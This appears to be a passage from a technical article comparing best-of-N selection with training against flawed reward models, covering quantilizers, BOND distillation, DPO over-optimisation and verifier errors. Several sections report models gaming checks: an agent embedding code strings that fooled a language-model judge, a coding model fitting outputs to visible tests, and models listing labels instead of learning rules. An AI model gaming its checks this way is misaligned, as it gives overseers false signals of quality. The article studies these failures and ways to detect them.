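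Hsu and colleagues tested Best-of-Tails on GSM8K, MATH and parts of a multiple-choice test, with up to 1,024 candidates from three small models. They report that best-of-N and soft best-of-N eventually lost accuracy as N grew, while InferenceTimePessimism levelled off early. Best-of-Tails reached a higher peak than InferenceTimePessimism and avoided the decline. Their formula for InferenceTimePessimism leaves out the original method's cutoff, which gives low-scoring answers no chance of being selected. Without the cutoff, the method is far less selective, so the comparison may make the original look more conservative than it is.

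The estimate of κ is unreliable with fewer than about 50 candidates, and κ₀ and λ still need tuning. More fundamentally, the distribution of scores doesn't show whether the highest ones are right. Best-of-Tails selects more strongly when high scores are rare, but those scores may be overestimates. In the example with 1% worthless answers, the scores would look the same if the top 1% were excellent instead.

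## Selecting with a scorer compared with training on it

A developer can use the same flawed scorer either to select answers or to train the model that writes them. Selection is arguably safer because it limits in advance how far the scorer's mistakes can change what users see. But that limit is weaker than it looks, and it disappears once the developer trains on the selected answers for several rounds.

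### The case for selection

Because best-of-N leaves the base model unchanged, a developer can immediately lower N, for all prompts or only some kinds, if the selected answers turn out to be bad. Undoing training means returning to an earlier copy of the model, which also loses anything useful it has learned since.

As shown earlier, best-of-N also makes any answer at most N times as likely as it is under the base model. If the base model gives a disastrous answer once in a million attempts, best-of-100 returns it less than once in 10,000, even if the scorer ranks it above everything else. The same limit applies to classes of answers, such as all those that recommend a dangerous dose. The average harm from best-of-N answers is likewise at most N times the average harm from the base model's answers. The developer can rely on these limits without knowing what mistakes the scorer makes.

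Reinforcement learning normally has no such guarantee. A penalty on KL divergence limits an average over all answers, so a rare answer can become vastly more likely without raising that average much. Training on one task can also change how the model behaves on others. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) reports that earlier research found that a model that learns to cheat in training can become misaligned much more broadly. Selection can't teach the model to cheat because it doesn't change the model, though it can still return an answer that cheats.

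### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a similar safeguard for powerful AI systems in a 2016 paper. Her *quantilizer* ranks the actions in a trusted distribution by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction q. The trusted distribution might weight actions by how likely a person is to take them. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that choosing from the top 10% has at most ten times the expected cost of following the trusted distribution. Taylor also proved that quantilizing is optimal among strategies that limit cost in this way.

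If the language model is the trusted distribution, best-of-N has the same cap as choosing at random from the top 1/N of its answers. The two methods still differ:

| | Best-of-100 | Random choice from the top 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Largest increase in any answer's probability | 100 times | 100 times |
| Win rate against the base model | 99.0% | 99.5% |
| KL divergence (nats) | 3.6 | 4.6 |

The quantilizer makes every answer in the top 1% a hundred times as likely, while best-of-100 reaches that factor only for answers at the very top. The quantilizer therefore has a higher win rate than best-of-N when both have the same cap on how much more likely any answer can become. Best-of-N has the higher win rate when both have the same KL divergence, and *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) shows that its trade-off between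 win rate and divergence is essentially the best possible. Sriraman and Block's rule of choosing at random from the top scorers is close to a quantilizer.

Taylor's guarantee assumes that the hidden cost of an action is never negative, so an action is never better than its score suggests. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that the guarantee still holds if there is a limit on how much better an action can be, and fails otherwise. Suppose 90% of actions in the trusted distribution are 10 units better than their scores suggest and 10% are 80 units worse. On average, the actions are 1 unit better than their scores suggest. But if the bad actions have the highest scores, choosing from the top 10% always gives a hidden cost of 80 units.

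Carey also tested quantilizers that imitated the highest-scoring human demonstrations in three simulated games. In one, the score measured how far a hopping robot leaned forward, and an agent trained by reinforcement learning leaned over and fell. The quantilizers beat the reinforcement-learning agents on true performance in all three games. Compared with imitating all the demonstrations, choosing from the top 1% was clearly better in the hopping game, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two.

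*Embedded Agency* raises the more basic problem of where a trusted distribution would come from. The forum post *Quantilizers and Generative Models* considers getting one from a language model trained on human writing and prompted to describe what a good and capable person would do. It concludes that selection adds power only by favouring answers less typical of the model, which weakens the reason for trusting them. It also argues that the gain probably does not justify the computing, compared with using a larger model. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) similarly predicts that limiting how strongly a system optimises would reduce performance too much to be a worthwhile safeguard.

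### When the cap does not protect

The cap, N times the base model's rate of bad answers, is useful only if it is small. If the scorer ranks 1% of answers far too highly, the cap at N = 100 is 100%, which is no limit. The actual chance of returning one of those answers is 63%.

The rate may be much higher than 1% if the base model has already learned to exploit similar scorers. Developers often sample candidates from a model that was itself trained by reinforcement learning with reward models or unit tests. The Qwen coding model described earlier fitted its code to the visible tests in 30% of runs on its training tasks. At that rate, four candidates include at least one such solution 76% of the time. The cap still holds relative to this model, but there is no longer reason to trust the model's own distribution of answers.

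Guided search also weakens the cap, because it selects at every step. If a program samples eight continuations at each of ten steps and keeps the best one each time, a complete answer can become up to 8¹⁰ (about a billion) times as likely. The program generates only as much text as eight complete answers, so the amount of sampling is a poor guide to how strongly it selects.

### Training on the winners

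To avoid sampling N answers for every request, developers often train a model to produce the highest-scoring answers directly. The simplest method is to fine-tune it on the best-of-N answers to a set of training prompts. Users then get something close to a best-of-N answer from a single sample.

*BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024), from Google DeepMind, describes a more elaborate version that trains the model to match best-of-N's distribution of answers. Fine-tuning on winners minimises the KL divergence between the two distributions in one direction. This encourages the model to cover every kind of winning answer, but it can leave too much probability on other answers. Minimising the divergence in the opposite direction concentrates the model on answers that best-of-N favours, at the risk of losing variety. BOND minimises a weighted sum of the two divergences.

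The second part amounts to reinforcement learning with log u as the reward, where u is the answer's quantile. Moving from the median to the 0.99 quantile raises the reward by 0.68, while moving from 0.99 to 0.9999 raises it by only 0.01. The reward therefore discourages bad answers much more than it encourages extreme scores. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that this makes the reward harder to exploit than an ordinary one.

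Their practical algorithm needs only three answers per prompt. Two come from the *anchor*, a slowly updated copy of the model, and one comes from the model in training. The algorithm fine-tunes the model on the better of the anchor's two answers, and penalises the third answer by log 16 if it scores below both. A median answer scores below both a quarter of the time, so its average reward is −¼ · log 16 = log ½, which equals log u at the median, where u = ½.

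In tests on Gemma 7B, an open Google model, this algorithm reached higher scores than a standard reinforcement-learning method at the same KL divergence. Google then used it to train the Gemma 1.1 models. The test scores came from the same reward model that guided the training, so they show efficient optimisation but can't show whether the reward model was over-optimised. In separate comparisons, the 7-billion-parameter Gemma 1.1 model was better than a similar-sized Mistral model at following instructions and at safety.

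### How repeated rounds multiply the cap

If a model has learned to reproduce best-of-10 exactly, taking the best of ten of its answers is equivalent to best-of-100 from the original model. After M rounds with N candidates each, the result is best-of-N^M. BOND moves its anchor so that training can use this effect to continue past the limit of a single round. *Faster WIND* (2024) is a later method for speeding up such repeated distillation.

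Six rounds at N = 10 raise the cap to a million. The table follows an answer that the original model gives once in a million attempts and that the scorer ranks above all others.

| Rounds at N = 10 | Equivalent N | KL divergence (nats) | Chance of giving that answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.4 | 0.001% |
| 2 | 100 | 3.6 | 0.01% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.1% |
| 4 | 10,000 | 8.2 | 1% |
| 5 | 100,000 | 10.5 | 10% |
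| 6 | 1,000,000 | 12.8 | 63% |

Each round draws only ten answers per prompt, or 60 over six rounds, whereas selecting this strongly from the original model would take a million per prompt. The model can't learn from an answer that never appears, but a training run samples many prompts, so a rare trick can still turn up. Suppose a trick works on every prompt and appears in one answer in a million. With 100,000 prompts, the first round produces a million answers, and about one of them contains the trick. That answer scores highest for its prompt, so the trick appears in one of the 100,000 selected answers. If the model learns to use the trick at that rate, the second round has about ten examples, the third about 100, and so on. An inspection of a few hundred answers would probably miss it until the fourth or fifth round.

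The protection that log u provides disappears in the same way. Each round measures quantiles against the latest model, so an answer that was near the top is now ranked against answers that are just as good. Real fine-tuning reproduces the winners only approximately and may spread a trick faster or slower than calculated here. A developer can also stop between rounds, check true quality, and retrain the scorer.

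### An early comparison with reinforcement learning

*WebGPT* compared the two uses of a reward model in 2021, with people judging the answers. It started with a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 model trained to browse the web by imitating human demonstrations. When the reward model picked the best of 64 answers from this model, people preferred the pick to a single answer from the same model 68% of the time. When the model was instead trained by reinforcement learning with the same reward model, people preferred its single answers to the original model's 58% of the time.

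The comparison gave best-of-64 far more computing per question than reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show that selection makes better use of a scorer. Browsing also suits selection, because 64 attempts can visit many different websites and the reward model can judge what they found. *WebGPT* also suggests that the reward model may have been more robust to selection than to reinforcement learning, because most of its training answers came from the imitation model and from best-of-N. Unlike selection, reinforcement learning also needed tuning.

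Combining reinforcement learning with selection was hardly better than using selection alone. Reinforcement learning may already have exploited the reward model's errors before selection began, and it makes a model's answers less varied, so there is less to select from. Gao and colleagues later found that over-optimisation can differ even when KL divergence is equal.

### Preference training without a reward model

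Over-optimisation can still happen without a separate scorer. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) trains the language model on people's comparisons without fitting a reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measuring both changes against the original model.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, on Reddit summaries. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, using seven settings for how far the models could move from their starting point, and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset. As the KL divergence from the starting model grew, the win rate rose and then fell. Models with loose limits did best after only a quarter of the training data. The smallest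 model got worse almost immediately. Of the three methods, IPO was the least prone to over-optimisation. The formula that Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning also fitted these curves well.

Rafailov and colleagues say this happens because comparisons leave most of the model's behaviour undetermined. Suppose there are three possible answers, A, B and C, and the data contain two comparisons, one favouring A over B and the other B over A. If the original model gave all three answers equal probability, a model that gives A and B 49% each and C 2% fits these data perfectly, but so does one that gives A and B 1% each and C 98%, although nobody has judged C. In a small simulation, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences absent from the training data. Best-of-N could have made such a sequence at most N times as likely.

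Preference data often favours longer answers, but penalising length didn't prevent the decline. How accurately a DPO or SLiC model predicted the human choices also didn't indicate how good its summaries would be. GPT-4 may have its own biases, but its judgements weren't used in training.

### Models that learn to exploit a check

Much recent training uses automatic checks in place of preference models, and models can learn to exploit these too. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, describes an agent whose training reward came partly from a language-model judge. The agent learned to put strings of code in its outputs that caused the judge to accept wrong actions. Adding a check on output style stopped this. The strings became more complex during training, so sampling from the original model might well not have produced the most effective ones.

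*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model against deliberately weakened checks while an exact check scored every attempt. In every replication run, the model trained on one overly lenient check ended with a lower true reward than a model trained on the exact check, and the difference was statistically significant in most runs. A second lenient check did even more damage. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes another form of exploitation, in which models that should find a general rule often list the label of every example instead. Reinforcement learning can also amplify exploits that a model learned in earlier fine-tuning.

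Zhang found almost no such growth after training a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model with either the original MBPP tests or the extra tests from MBPP+. After 400 steps, the model trained on the extra tests was only 0.20 points better on new problems, and the data ruled out an advantage of more than about 0.75 points. The share of rewarded programs that were wrong stayed flat during training. The untrained model already wrote the same wrong programs, so training seemed to select existing mistakes rather than teach new ones. Two other small models gave similar results.

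*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) offers an explanation for why such experiments disagree. In theory, training on a pass-or-fail check with a KL penalty multiplies the probability of every accepted answer to a prompt by the same factor. The share of accepted answers that are wrong then stays the same, as it does when a program resamples until an answer passes. Real training differs because the model uses the same weights for every prompt. If the check accepts a wrong answer on one prompt, the model becomes more likely to give it on others, and if the check rejects it, the model becomes less likely to do so.

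One experiment used a tiny model that learned 64 single-digit multiplications. For each prompt, the check accepted the correct product and exactly one wrong answer, so its error rate was always the same. The experiment varied for how many prompts the check accepted the same wrong answer. Before training, about 12.8% of accepted answers were wrong.

| Prompts that accept the same wrong answer | Wrong share of accepted answers after training | True accuracy |
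|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 97.4% |
| All 64 | 16.0% | 84.0% |

The 16.0% is an average over ten runs that ranged from 2% to 56%, and the median was slightly below the starting level. With a learning rate three times as high, the wrong share rose in all ten runs, by 60 percentage points on average. When each prompt had its own separate parameters, the number of prompts that accepted the same answer made no difference. The model is far too small to predict the results in a large one, but the mechanism applies to any model that shares weights across prompts.

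### Selection as an early test of a scorer

Best-of-N needs no training, so it is an easy way to look for flaws in a scorer before training on it. One pool of labelled answers is enough to estimate the result for every N up to the size of the pool. If the quality of the selected answers starts to fall before N exceeds a few hundred, the scorer needs repair before anyone trains on it.

Zhang's results support this kind of test. Zhang drew 16 programs per task from the model before training and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. The counts had a rank correlation of 0.80 with how much reward went to such programs during training. A later audit confirmed that about 48% of the rewarded programs that failed the extra tests were wrong. Zhang also cites a 2026 experiment by Zhou in which best-of-N alone reproduced the inflated scores that a model had got by training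 against a language-model judge.

A good result from a best-of-N test is much weaker evidence about training than a bad one. A test with 10,000 samples has only a 1% chance of including an exploit that appears once in a million answers, whereas a long training run may draw many millions. Training can also build up an exploit gradually from versions that each earn a little more reward, and the base model may have practically no chance of writing the final version. Selection treats every prompt separately, so it can't show how a mistake on one prompt would spread to others during training. The test can also overstate the risk, because shared weights may suppress a wrong answer that the scorer accepts on only a few prompts.

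Other tests can cover some of these gaps. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes *fuzzing* the check before training, which means feeding it many unusual inputs to find wrong ones it accepts. This can expose flaws that the base model would almost never reach. Li and colleagues recommend looking for wrong answers that the model already gives, and the check accepts, on many prompts. In their experiment, two repairs that removed the same number of errors from the check led to true accuracies that differed by up to 38 points.

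Some exploits develop only during training, so true quality needs to be checked while training runs. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* proposes auditing some of the model's answers for correctness and using the results to adjust each training update. In a simplified setting with one decision per prompt, this reduced exploitation and increased the share of correct answers.
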